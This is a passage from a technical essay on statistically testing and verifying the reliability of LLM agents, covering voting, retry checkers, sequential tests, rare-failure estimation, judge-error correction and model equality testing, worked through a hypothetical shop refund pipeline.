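calls on average to keep the overall failure probability at or below δ. For 1,000 steps, a 10% failure probability and a model that is right 55% of the time, this is about 178 calls per step. The rule used by MAKER would need a lead of 46 votes and about 460 calls per step. A cleverer way of counting votes could therefore save at most a constant factor on these tasks. MAKER managed with three votes because its model was almost always right.

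### When the most common answer is wrong

Under the voting formula, a larger required lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win when p is below one half. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, the correct answer wins 23% of votes with a required lead of three and 1.7% with a required lead of ten.

Even a few such steps limit what voting can achieve. If 0.1% of steps are like this, a 1,000-step task has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of containing none of them. Even with enough votes to make every other step safe, the task therefore succeeds at most about 37% of the time. In the refund pipeline, the decision call might misread one clause of the policy in the same way every time. If that clause applies to 0.3% of requests, the call exceeds a budget of 0.2% however many votes it takes.

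Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves to look for shared errors. No move was wrong both times. This is encouraging, but a sample of that size can't rule out that 0.03% of moves are nearly always wrong, which would be about 300 moves in the full puzzle.

The full run contained some shared errors. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long responses, more moves had two wrong answers in the first two votes than independent errors would produce. The excess was larger when a program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Red-flagging removed many of these cases. It had little effect on the average error rate because long responses were rare, so it helped mainly by making errors less likely to coincide.

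MAKER needed 18 votes for one move, on which the model often misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed an illegal move. The wrong responses gave the same move but recorded the resulting positions in two different ways, so MAKER counted them as two separate answers. This split the wrong votes, so the correct answer won partly by luck.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same voting rule on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line. On most moves the models almost never erred, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with n = 14, none with n = 15 and 96% with n = 16. A longer task was sometimes easier because it happened to avoid the hard moves, so the success rate at one length can be a poor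 predictor of the rate at the next.

To fix this, they had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed, and counted votes from predictions that started at neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's success at n = 13 from zero to 76%. However, the method accepts a move immediately if all the first answers agree. If the model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time for some move, 13 first answers would all agree on it about 88% of the time, and the method would accept it.

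Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had difficulty with largely different moves. Mixing models should therefore help more than taking extra votes from one, though some inputs will be hard for all of them. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues found that errors were still uneven in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. On chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied sharply between steps, and a single average did not describe the results.

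*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts the mathematics of error-correcting codes to agents that check one another's work. Its theory predicts how many parts of a task will stay unresolved when agents abstain, checkers time out or messages get lost. The theory excludes correlated failures and assumes that every message that arrives is correct, so it would cover a policy lookup that returns nothing, but not one that returns last year's policy.

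### Retrying until a checker accepts

A checker can help where voting cannot, because it may recognize a mistake that the model makes often. Suppose the decision call is right 90% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of right decisions and 10% of wrong ones. The pipeline samples new decisions until the checker accepts one. Each attempt produces an accepted right decision with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The share of accepted decisions that are wrong is therefore

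0.01 / (0.855 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2%.

This is much better than 10% and takes only 1.16 attempts on average, but it is still nearly six times the call's budget of 0.2%.

More retries don't reduce the 1.2%, because every new attempt has the same odds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, separate the two ways in which such a step can fail. If the checker rejects an attempt with probability ρ, a share α of accepted answers is wrong, and the pipeline allows R attempts, the step fails with probability

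ρ^R + (1 − ρ^R) · α.

The first term is the chance of running out of attempts, and the second is the chance of accepting a wrong answer. In the example, ρ is 0.135. The failure probability is 14.5% with one attempt, 3.0% with two and 1.4% with three, but it never falls below 1.2%. If the refund pipeline refers a request to a person when attempts run out, running out no longer counts as a failure, but accepting a wrong answer still does.

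Liu and colleagues prove that N such steps in a chain all succeed with probability at least [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N. In the worst case their assumptions allow, a finite number of retries can keep the chain's failure probability within δ only if α is below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For five calls and a 1% failure target, α must be below 0.201%, close to the additive budget of 1%/5 = 0.2%.

Their result assumes that repeated attempts from the same state are independent and have the same odds, and that the limits on ρ and α hold at every correct state the chain can reach, not just on average across requests. Suppose the model is always right on eight requests in nine and right only 10% of the time on the ninth, so that it is again right 90% of the time overall. After one attempt, 1.2% of accepted decisions are wrong, as before. But most of the rejected requests are hard ones, and on those nearly half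 of the decisions the checker accepts are wrong. The share of accepted decisions that are wrong therefore rises to 2.0% with two attempts, and to 5.4% if the pipeline keeps going until every request has an accepted decision. A low limit on attempts, followed by referral to a person, avoids most of this increase.

A better checker helps more than extra retries. Zhao and colleagues show that each additional independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is wrong by the ratio of the checker's acceptance rate for wrong answers to its acceptance rate for right ones. In the original example, where every request has the same odds, this ratio is 0.10/0.95, so a second check reduces the error rate from 1.2% to about 0.12%. If the second check uses the same model and always repeats the first verdict, the error rate stays at 1.2%.

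Checking after every step can be expensive. Zhao and colleagues also analyse a pipeline that checks its work every k steps and, if it finds a mistake, returns to the last state that passed. Suppose the checker is perfect and costs as much as c model calls, and each step goes wrong with probability ε. The expected cost of n steps is

(n/k) · (k + c) · (1 − ε)^(−k),

and the best interval is roughly √(c/ε). On chains of 16 arithmetic steps, GPT-6 Astra erred on about 4.9% of steps and completed 51 of 100 chains without correction. At a checking cost of 0.874 model calls, the best interval is about four steps. With that interval, the model completed 99 of another 100 chains at a cost equivalent to about 25 calls. Ordinary code could check this arithmetic perfectly. No comparable program can check whether a refund policy supports an unusual complaint.

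### The recovery lemma in Agent Behavioral Contracts

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj considers an agent that breaks a rule and then returns to compliance. Suppose each step complies with probability q, and the agent recovers from a violation with probability r, all independently. Without recovery, the probability of complying at all T steps is q^T. With recovery, his lemma states that the probability of recovering from every violation is at least

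1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

He concludes that recovery makes the probability of success decay linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. In his example, a run has T = 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability q = 0.99, and a failed step is recovered with probability r = 0.95. Recovery raises the probability that the whole run succeeds from 0.366 to at least 0.95.

The bound is correct, but the conclusion about decay is not. A step contains an unrecovered violation with probability (1 − q)(1 − r), so under the lemma's own assumptions the exact probability of a run without one is

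(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))^T.

This is still exponential decay, only slower. In the example, the probability of success over 100 steps is 0.9995^100, or 0.951. The linear bound comes from adding up the failure probabilities, which would also give a linear bound for an agent that never recovers. At 2,000 steps the bound reaches zero, while the exact probability of success is 0.368.

Recovery reduces the rate of unrecovered failures by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is 20 when r = 0.95, so the agent can run about 20 times as long with the same reliability. This gain depends on r really being 0.95 and staying there. In Bhardwaj's twelve-turn sessions, the reported recovery rate was 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3. With q = 0.99 and r = 0.17, the probability of completing 100 steps without an unrecovered failure would be only about 0.43.

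His experiments also don't show that recovery improved behaviour. When Bhardwaj disabled the monitor's corrective prompts, his overall reliability index fell by about 0.21 on average, and he concluded that recovery contributed more than any other component. But for all four models, the number of soft violations per session and the soft compliance score were identical with and without recovery. The index has a separate term for recovery, so it can fall even when the agent's behaviour does not change. If the monitor recorded its scores before each correction, as one passage of the paper suggests, those scores could not have shown an improvement.

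### A mean-reverting model of drift

Bhardwaj uses a second model for gradual change. The *drift* D(t) measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. He assumes that it follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts, γ is how strongly the contract pulls it back, and σ dW is random noise. The pull grows with the drift, so on average D settles where the two balance, at α/γ. If α is 0.02 per turn and γ is 0.2, the average drift settles at 0.1. D varies randomly around this level with variance σ²/(2γ).

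These results are standard mathematics for an *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, but the equation itself is an assumption. It requires a constant tendency to drift, a pull against drift that is always proportional to the drift, and noise of constant size. The model cannot show that contracts keep drift bounded, because the pull that bounds drift is one of its assumptions. Bhardwaj's condition that γ exceed α guarantees only that the average drift is below 1, the maximum of the scale.

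The measurements fit the drift model only loosely. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for the first eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. All four language models in the experiment drifted more in the second half of the session. In the drift model, average drift moves towards its long-run level quickly at first, then more and more slowly, so it can't stay flat and then start to climb. Twelve turns may be too few to tell whether drift eventually settles. Bhardwaj recorded no drift scores for agents without a contract, so the experiment can't show whether the contract reduced drift.

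### Actions that cannot be undone

Recovery works only if the agent can return to an acceptable state. Once the refund pipeline has paid a stranger, the shop should probably assume the chance of recovery is zero.

For such actions, the order of the steps matters more than the quality of the correction. Suppose the pipeline selects a wrong account in 1% of runs, and a check detects 95% of these mistakes. If the check runs before payment and blocks the mistakes it detects, 0.05% of runs pay a wrong account, which is within the shop's cap of 0.1%. If it runs after payment, 1% of runs still pay a wrong account, although the shop learns about most of them.

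The pipeline should vote on a proposed payment and check it before any money is sent. Ordinary software can then carry out the accepted version once. If the payment system sends the money but its confirmation gets lost, a pipeline that tries again may pay twice. Retries are safe if each payment has a unique number and the payment system refuses to process the same number twice.

The shop can also make some actions reversible for a while. If the payment software holds each refund for an hour before sending it, a later check or a complaint from the customer can still cancel it. The customer waits longer for the money, so the shop might hold only large refunds and refunds to recently changed bank details.

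## Accepting or rejecting an agent from sampled runs

The shop has to decide from a limited number of runs whether to accept its refund pipeline. In *statistical model checking*, an engineer states a property that every finished run either satisfies or violates, such as "no wrong outcome within 30 steps", then generates runs, checks each one and draws a conclusion about how probable the property is. The engineer needs a way to generate runs and a judge (a program, model or person) to decide whether each run violated the property, but doesn't need the agent's transition probabilities.

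Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed this approach in 2002 to test whether a property holds with at least a required probability. In 2004, Thomas Hérault and colleagues used sampling to estimate the probability itself. Both groups wanted to avoid exploring the huge state spaces that exact verification has to cover. This problem is extreme for language-model agents.

### Estimating a failure rate

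Suppose a fraction p̂ of n independent runs fail, and the true failure rate is p. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Estimating the failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires the right-hand side to be at most 0.05 when ε = 0.01, which takes ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. It takes this many because the inequality allows for a failure rate of 50%, where results vary most. If the rate is near 1%, about 380 runs usually give the same precision. But an error of one percentage point is as large as the shop's entire tolerance.

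*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) gives an idea of the resources such runs require. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues used MultiVeStA, a statistical model checker that repeats a simulation until its estimates are precise enough. They applied it to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In a modified version, one of the roughly 320 agents used a small language model to decide which of its neighbours were similar.

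MultiVeStA estimated the share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.1 wide. Both versions needed only 20 simulations. The original ran them in about 2 seconds. The modified version took 8,917 seconds because it made 61 model calls per simulation, at about 7.3 seconds each. At that speed, 18,445 runs of a five-call refund pipeline would take almost eight days if the calls ran one after another.

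Twenty simulations were enough because each one produced an average over hundreds of agents, which varies little, whereas a refund run produces only a yes or a no. Blando and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions, but only one agent used the language model, so even frequent mistakes would probably have barely moved the average. Their direct checks of the model's answers are more informative. The two smallest models they tried chose wrong tools or got stuck. The two larger ones were right in all 24 trials, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

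### Wald's sequential test

Deciding whether an agent is good enough usually takes fewer runs than estimating its failure rate precisely. The sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s weighs the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. The tester chooses one success rate that is clearly acceptable and another that is clearly unacceptable. The evidence is the sum

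Λ = Σ ln(P[result | unacceptable rate] / P[result | acceptable rate]).

Bhardwaj uses this test in AgentAssay, and his example sets the acceptable success rate at 0.90 and the unacceptable rate at 0.80. The test should reject an agent at 0.90 with probability at most 0.05, and accept one at 0.80 with probability at most 0.10. Each success adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.118, to Λ, and each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.693, so one failure offsets almost six successes. The tester accepts the agent when Λ falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and rejects it when Λ rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. Twenty straight successes are therefore enough to accept an agent, and five straight failures are enough to reject it.

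A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 100 for similar error rates. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for an agent at either 0.90 or 0.80. (Bhardwaj's example has 52 and 34, but his own formula does not give the second figure.)

The rates between 0.80 and 0.90 form the *indifference region*, where the test has no guaranteed error rate. An agent with a success rate of 0.855 takes the longest to judge, about 80 runs on average. The test accepts it about 56% of the time, which is a problem if the specification requires 0.90. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness in a published proposal for testing driver-assistance systems. The chance of accepting a substandard system stays within its stated limit only if both ends of the region are at least as strict as the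 tolerance.

The shop could therefore use 1% as its unacceptable failure rate and 0.2% as its acceptable one. If it limits the risk of wrongly accepting the pipeline to 5% and of wrongly rejecting it to 10%, it can accept the pipeline after 360 clean runs. Each failure adds about 200 clean runs to that requirement, and the shop rejects the pipeline if two failures occur within about the first 120 runs. Testing a pipeline that fails in 0.2% of runs would take about 490 runs on average.

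### Tests that allow no failures

A simpler rule accepts the pipeline only if n independent runs contain no failures. A pipeline with failure rate ε passes with probability (1 − ε)^n. To keep this probability at or below α, the shop needs

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε).

| What the test shows at 95% confidence | Clean runs required |
|---|---|
| The whole pipeline fails in less than 1% of runs | 299 end-to-end runs |
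| The pipeline pays a wrong account in less than 0.1% of runs | 2,995 end-to-end runs |
| One call fails in less than 0.2% of runs | 1,497 runs of that call |
| Each of the five calls fails in less than 0.2% of runs | 2,301 runs of each call |
| The failure rates of the five calls add up to less than 1% | 300 runs of each call |

Certifying all five calls separately with a joint confidence of 95% takes 2,301 runs of each call. The tests' chances of accepting a bad call can add up, as Betschinske and colleagues explain for two tests, so each of the five tests can have an error probability of only 1%.

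With a single test of the summed failure rate, the shop needs 1,500 runs of individual calls instead of 11,505. If the five rates add up to 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs of each call is at most e^(−0.01n), which is below 5% when n = 300. The 299 end-to-end runs involve almost the same number of calls and also test the real handoffs, so they are the better choice once the whole pipeline exists.

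Separate certificates require more runs because they establish more. After 300 clean runs of each call, the shop knows only that each call fails less than 1% of the time, and one call might account for nearly the whole allowance. Certifying that the payment call fails less than 0.2% of the time would let the shop reuse that call in another pipeline or hold a supplier responsible for it. The shop could also replace one call and retest only the replacement, provided it doesn't change what the later calls receive.

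Checking the caps for particular groups requires runs from those groups. Showing a failure rate below 2% among customers with new bank details takes 149 clean runs. If these customers send 2% of requests, a random sample would need about 7,450 requests to include that many, so sampling the group directly is better.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good pipelines. A pipeline that fails in 0.2% of runs has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. If the shop plans 473 runs and allows one failure, it has the same 95% confidence and rejects this pipeline only 24% of the time.

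Bayesian calculations can seem to require less evidence. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate before any testing. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice, about 192 clean runs make it 95% probable that the failure rate is below 1%. But a pipeline that fails in exactly 1% of runs would also produce 192 clean runs about 15% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less testing, which seems right unless the shop has good evidence for a favourable prior.

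### Very rare failures

The number of runs needed without a failure is inversely proportional to the failure rate to be shown. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million such runs. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot feasibly establish the failure rates expected of life-critical software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year, pointing out that, without other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours.

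Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce road testing for driver-assistance systems and found none that could fully replace it. One of the more useful approaches splits a rare failure into two more frequent events. Suppose the refund pipeline pays a wrong account only if it selects a wrong order and a later check misses the mistake. If 368 runs contain no wrong selections, the shop can conclude with 97.5% confidence that they occur in less than 1% of runs. If the check then catches 36 out of 36 wrong selections, the shop can conclude, again with 97.5% confidence, that the check misses less than 10% of them. Together, these results show with 95% confidence that wrong payments occur in less than 0.1% of runs. The two tests take 404 runs, whereas testing for wrong payments directly would take 2,995.

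However, the 36 mistakes have to resemble those the pipeline makes. Engineers might invent mistakes that are easier to catch than real ones, and mistakes recorded from an older model may no longer be typical. In the driving example, Betschinske and colleagues see the same problem with recordings from earlier vehicles.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a way to estimate rare failure rates of language models with far fewer samples. The method uses the difference between a model before and after safety training to push the model in the direction that makes failures more common. It then measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to the original model. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs and a low-compute scan of unlabelled ones, the researchers estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000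 for versions of Qwen3-8B. Direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands of outputs at such rates.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method pauses partway through many texts, uses the model's internal activity to judge which seem likely to end in a failure, and continues more copies of those. Each copy carries less weight in the final estimate to correct for the extra sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related idea to estimate the probability that a model's top choice is a particular token. It breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. If a failure requires passing five levels, and one in ten of the samples that reach each level passes it, the failure's probability is one in 100,000,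 but no single level's pass rate is hard to measure.

These methods would help a model's developer more than the shop, because they need token probabilities or access to the model's internals, which many providers do not offer. They were also developed for text from a single model, whereas a refund run involves databases and several calls. Extrapolation can also give the wrong rate if the rare failures have a different cause from the common ones, so an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000 is weaker evidence than 300,000 clean runs.

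### AgentAssay and changes in behaviour

AgentAssay, which Bhardwaj released in March 2026, has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. It calculates a 95% *Wilson interval* from the observed success rate, which is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. The agent passes if the entire range is at or above the required rate and fails if the entire range is below it. If the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. If the required rate is the shop's 99%, an agent that never fails needs 381 runs to pass.

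The inconclusive verdict is useful because it stops a team from treating a lack of evidence as a pass. But α has a different meaning here than in AgentAssay's version of Wald's test. In this verdict, α = 0.05 limits the risk of accepting a bad agent, while in Wald's test α limits the risk of rejecting a good agent and β = 0.10 limits the risk of accepting a bad one. A pass from Wald's test at these settings therefore has a confidence level of about 90%.

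The experiments used 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, and cost $227. Bhardwaj compared testing methods on four of the models, repeating each check 25 times. Wald's test stopped after an average of 22 trials, 78% fewer than the 100 in a fixed-size test.

However, every agent in this comparison succeeded in every trial. The number of trials did not vary because an agent that never fails always reaches the acceptance threshold after the same number of runs. The saving therefore follows mostly from the arithmetic of the test, and would be smaller for an agent whose success rate is close to the required rate.

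A method called *behavioural fingerprinting* detected changes 86% of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none. A fingerprint reduces each trace to 14 numbers describing features such as the tools used, length, errors and cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. The success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so 0% is the correct result for a pass/fail test. Bhardwaj plans experiments with deliberately damaged agents, which would be a fairer comparison.

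An agent's behaviour can change without its quality falling. If a new version of the refund pipeline writes shorter replies and skips a redundant database query, its fingerprint changes, but customers may be better off. Conversely, a version that sends money to the wrong account could have an unchanged fingerprint if it uses the same tools and takes the same number of steps at the same cost. Bhardwaj's comparison also doesn't give the rate of false alarms on unchanged agents, so the 86% is hard to interpret. A changed fingerprint seems a good reason to inspect some runs, but not to reject the agent.

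Bhardwaj's full system needs no new trials because it analyses recorded traces. This works for questions about the version that produced the recordings, but, as he notes, a new version still has to run before anyone can tell whether it is worse.

### Repeated runs on the same requests

All of these run counts assume independent runs on requests drawn from the population that the specification covers. Running the same requests many times gives much less information about that population, because an agent tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same request. If a team runs each of m requests k times, and two runs on the same request have correlation ρ, the results are worth about

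mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 30 runs on each of 100 requests and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth only about 194. Further repeats would hardly help, since the number can never exceed 100/0.5 = 200.

A confidence interval can allow for this by treating each request as a unit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares many pairs of reviews from 82 scientific papers, uses a *cluster bootstrap*. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculates the result from all their reviews, and repeats this 10,000 times to see how much the result varies. The shop could resample its requests in the same way. But if no run failed, no resample would contain a failure either, and the interval would have zero width. For a test that allows no failures, the shop should use a new request for every run.

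Repeated runs are still useful for finding requests that fail occasionally. A request that fails 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to use results on related prompts to choose which prompts to run more after a few runs without failures.

Bensalem and colleagues warn that standard statistical bounds do not apply to agents, partly because each step of a run depends on the earlier ones. This dependence is a problem for tests that count steps, but not for an end-to-end test, which counts each run once, as long as separate runs don't influence one another. An agent that remembers earlier customers would violate this condition. So would a provider that reuses stored answers to identical requests or updates the model during the test, as Bhardwaj points out. He tries to avoid stored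 answers by varying the temperature between trials, but by his own definition this tests a mixture of different agents.

### Retesting and continuous monitoring

A team can also invalidate a test by repeating it until the agent passes. A pipeline that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test. With a fresh set of runs each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The chance is the same if the team changes the pipeline before each attempt but the changes don't affect its failure rate.

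Extending a test after a disappointing result causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose the shop plans to accept a pipeline if 299 runs produce no failures but, after exactly one failure, extends the test to 473 runs and accepts if there are no more. Accepting with no failures in 299 runs or with at most one in 473 is valid if the shop chooses one rule in advance. Combining them this way raises the probability of accepting a pipeline that fails 1% of the time from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore insist on a new test after a failure.

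The shop can allow for retests by making each one stricter. It could permit an error probability of 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous probability on each later attempt. These add up to at most 5%, however many attempts there are. The first attempt would require 368 clean runs, the second 437, and each later attempt 69 more than the one before.

Some tests remain valid even if the shop looks at the results after every run and stops whenever it likes. One works like a bet against the claim that the pipeline fails in at least 1% of runs. The shop starts with an imaginary €1. After each clean run it multiplies its money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and after each failure by 0.2. If the pipeline fails in exactly 1% of runs, the bet is fair, because the expected amount after the next run equals the current amount:

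0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.

If the pipeline fails more often, the shop loses money on average. A gambler in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning €1 into €20. The shop can therefore accept the pipeline with 95% confidence as soon as it has €20. This takes 373 clean runs instead of 299, plus about 200 more for each failure.

Such methods are known as *anytime-valid inference*. Bensalem and colleagues recommend them for keeping guarantees up to date while an agent is in use, although the methods give wider intervals than a test with a fixed number of runs. After launch, the shop could reverse the bet to detect deterioration, multiplying its money by 5 after a failure and by 0.99/0.998 after a clean run. An alarm at €20 would have at most a 5% chance of ever going off while the failure rate stayed at 0.2% or below. But the alarm gets slower as clean runs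 accumulate. Two early failures would trigger it, while after 1,000 clean runs it would take seven failures in quick succession. The shop should therefore restart the bet regularly and allow for the extra false alarms.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The shop's tests count what the judge reports, which may differ from what happened. Let θ be the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of correct runs that it flags by mistake. The expected share of flagged runs is

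q = tθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (q − f) / (t − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction in this way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Bhardwaj instead multiplies the probability that the agent is right by the probability that the judge is right. This product omits the wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

Suppose a call fails in 0.2% of runs, and its judge flags 90% of failures and 1% of correct runs. The judge then flags about 1.18% of all runs, and about 85% of those flags are false alarms. Even a call that never fails would receive about 15 flags in 1,497 runs, so it would have practically no chance of passing a test that allows no flags.

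In principle, the correction recovers the true rate: (0.0118 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) is about 0.002. But the false-alarm rate must be known very precisely. If it is really 0.8% and the correction assumes 1%, the corrected failure rate comes out slightly below zero. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 1% to within 0.05 percentage points would take roughly 150,000 correct runs with reliable labels, so checking 1,497 runs by hand would be far easier.

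Real judges are often less accurate than this one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* tested GPT-5.4 on whether two review comments made a similar point. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones. Its false-alarm rate was 3.2%, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals and suggests how to divide the labelled examples between correct and incorrect outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when t and f are close together. It also notes that a team can reuse a judge's measured error rates for a new model only if the judge makes the same errors on the new model as on the old one. A different writing style in the new model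 could easily make its errors differ.

For rare failures, it is probably better to have a person review every flagged run, which removes the false alarms, so the only remaining errors are failures the judge misses. If the judge catches at least 90% of failures, a true failure rate of 0.2% produces confirmed failures in at least 0.18% of runs. The shop would then need 1,663 runs without a confirmed failure instead of 1,497, and a person would review only about 17 of them. The shop would still need evidence for the 90% from failures like those the pipeline produces, and any uncertainty about that figure would reduce the overall confidence.

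### Testing closeness to a reference model

A team that moves a pinned model to new hardware wants to know whether its behaviour has stayed close to the original's. The team can't feasibly estimate total variation distance, a natural measure of this, over whole texts from samples alone. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (2017) shows that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows roughly as S/ln S, where S is the number of possible outcomes. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10^1277 possible texts of 250 tokens. Most are gibberish that the model would almost never write, but there are still far too many sensible ones for the estimate to be feasible.

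Testing only whether the distance is below a tolerance doesn't avoid this difficulty. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (2026) explains that a series of such tests at different tolerances would give an estimate of the distance.

The problem becomes much easier with more access. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) treats the question as one about what an API, the interface through which users reach a model, reveals. If the team can calculate the exact probabilities P(x) and Q(x) that the two models give to any text x, it can use the formula

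d(P, Q) = E[max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))],

where the texts x come from P. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's 18,445 samples give the distance to within one percentage point. Even then, the distance counts harmless changes of wording.

Practical tests therefore compare chosen features of the outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares how similar outputs are within each model's sample with how similar they are across the two samples. In the paper's preferred version, two texts are similar if they have the same tokens in the same positions. The tester can estimate how large a difference chance could produce by repeatedly shuffling the outputs between the two samples and recalculating the measure.

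With about ten outputs for each of 25 prompts, this test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of a model, so it usually detected them. It was much weaker at detecting a change to 16-bit numbers. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from the weights released by Meta.

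The choice of features has the same role as an observation map. If the only feature is whether an answer is correct, the test ignores every other difference. If the feature is the exact text, small samples may contain no repeated texts, so the test has nothing to compare.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, tested which tool a model selects when several would do the job equally well, a feature better suited to agents. They gave each model 20 such choices 50 times, in random order, and compared how often the models selected each tool. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 models and never rejected a model when they compared it with itself. When they added a provider's system prompt to an unchanged model, the test wrongly classified it as a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test and 53% for another text-based test.

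Ignoring a hidden system prompt makes sense when testing whether the provider is serving the right model. It may be the wrong choice for the shop, since such a prompt could change how the model decides refunds. Even if the provider passes that test, the shop should compare refund decisions and payments on its own requests.

A more basic problem is that equality tests assume two systems are the same unless the data show otherwise, so a small test can easily "pass" two very different systems. With 100 runs of each version, a standard test would miss a fall in the approval rate from 70% to 60% about two thirds of the time. With enough runs, it would reject almost any new version over a trivial difference.

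Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, reverse the usual null hypothesis. Their tests assume that two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin, and declare them equivalent only if the data provide enough evidence against this. They found that a common approximation declares equivalence too often when the margin is small. Their resampling-based alternative controls this error better but needs more data to recognize distributions that are close.

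A refund decision has only three outcomes (approve, refuse or pass to a human), so the total variation distance is the largest of the three differences in probability. Suppose the old version approves 70% of 10,000 requests and the new one 69%, with a smaller difference in refusals and a similar one in referrals. The 95% upper limit on the difference in approvals is about 2.1 percentage points. The shop could accept the new version with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2.

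## Verifying a probabilistic model of the agent

*Probabilistic model checking* can estimate, without new runs, how a stricter step limit or an extra check would change an agent's failure rate. A test on sampled runs only measures how often the tested version fails. An engineer builds a small model of the agent, usually a labelled Markov chain, and a program such as PRISM or Storm calculates the probability of a bad outcome in the model. The result applies to the agent only as far as the model resembles the agent.

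### A chain solved by hand

Suppose that at each step an agent continues with probability 0.90, finishes correctly with probability 0.095 and pays a wrong account with probability 0.005. Let w be the probability that the run ends in a wrong payment. Either the agent pays wrongly now, or it continues and faces the same odds again:

w = 0.005 + 0.90 · w.

This gives w = 0.005/0.10, or 5%. A run takes 1/0.10 = 10 steps on average. With a limit of 30 steps, the probability of a wrong payment is 0.05 × (1 − 0.90^30), or about 4.8%. A larger chain has one equation for each state, and the model checker solves them together.

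If the agent's true transitions match the chain only up to ε = 0.002, the expected-length bound allows an error of 0.002 × 10 = 0.02, or two percentage points. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 7%, and both extremes are possible. For example, an agent that pays wrongly with probability 0.007 at each step and finishes correctly with probability 0.093 ends 7% of its runs in a wrong payment.

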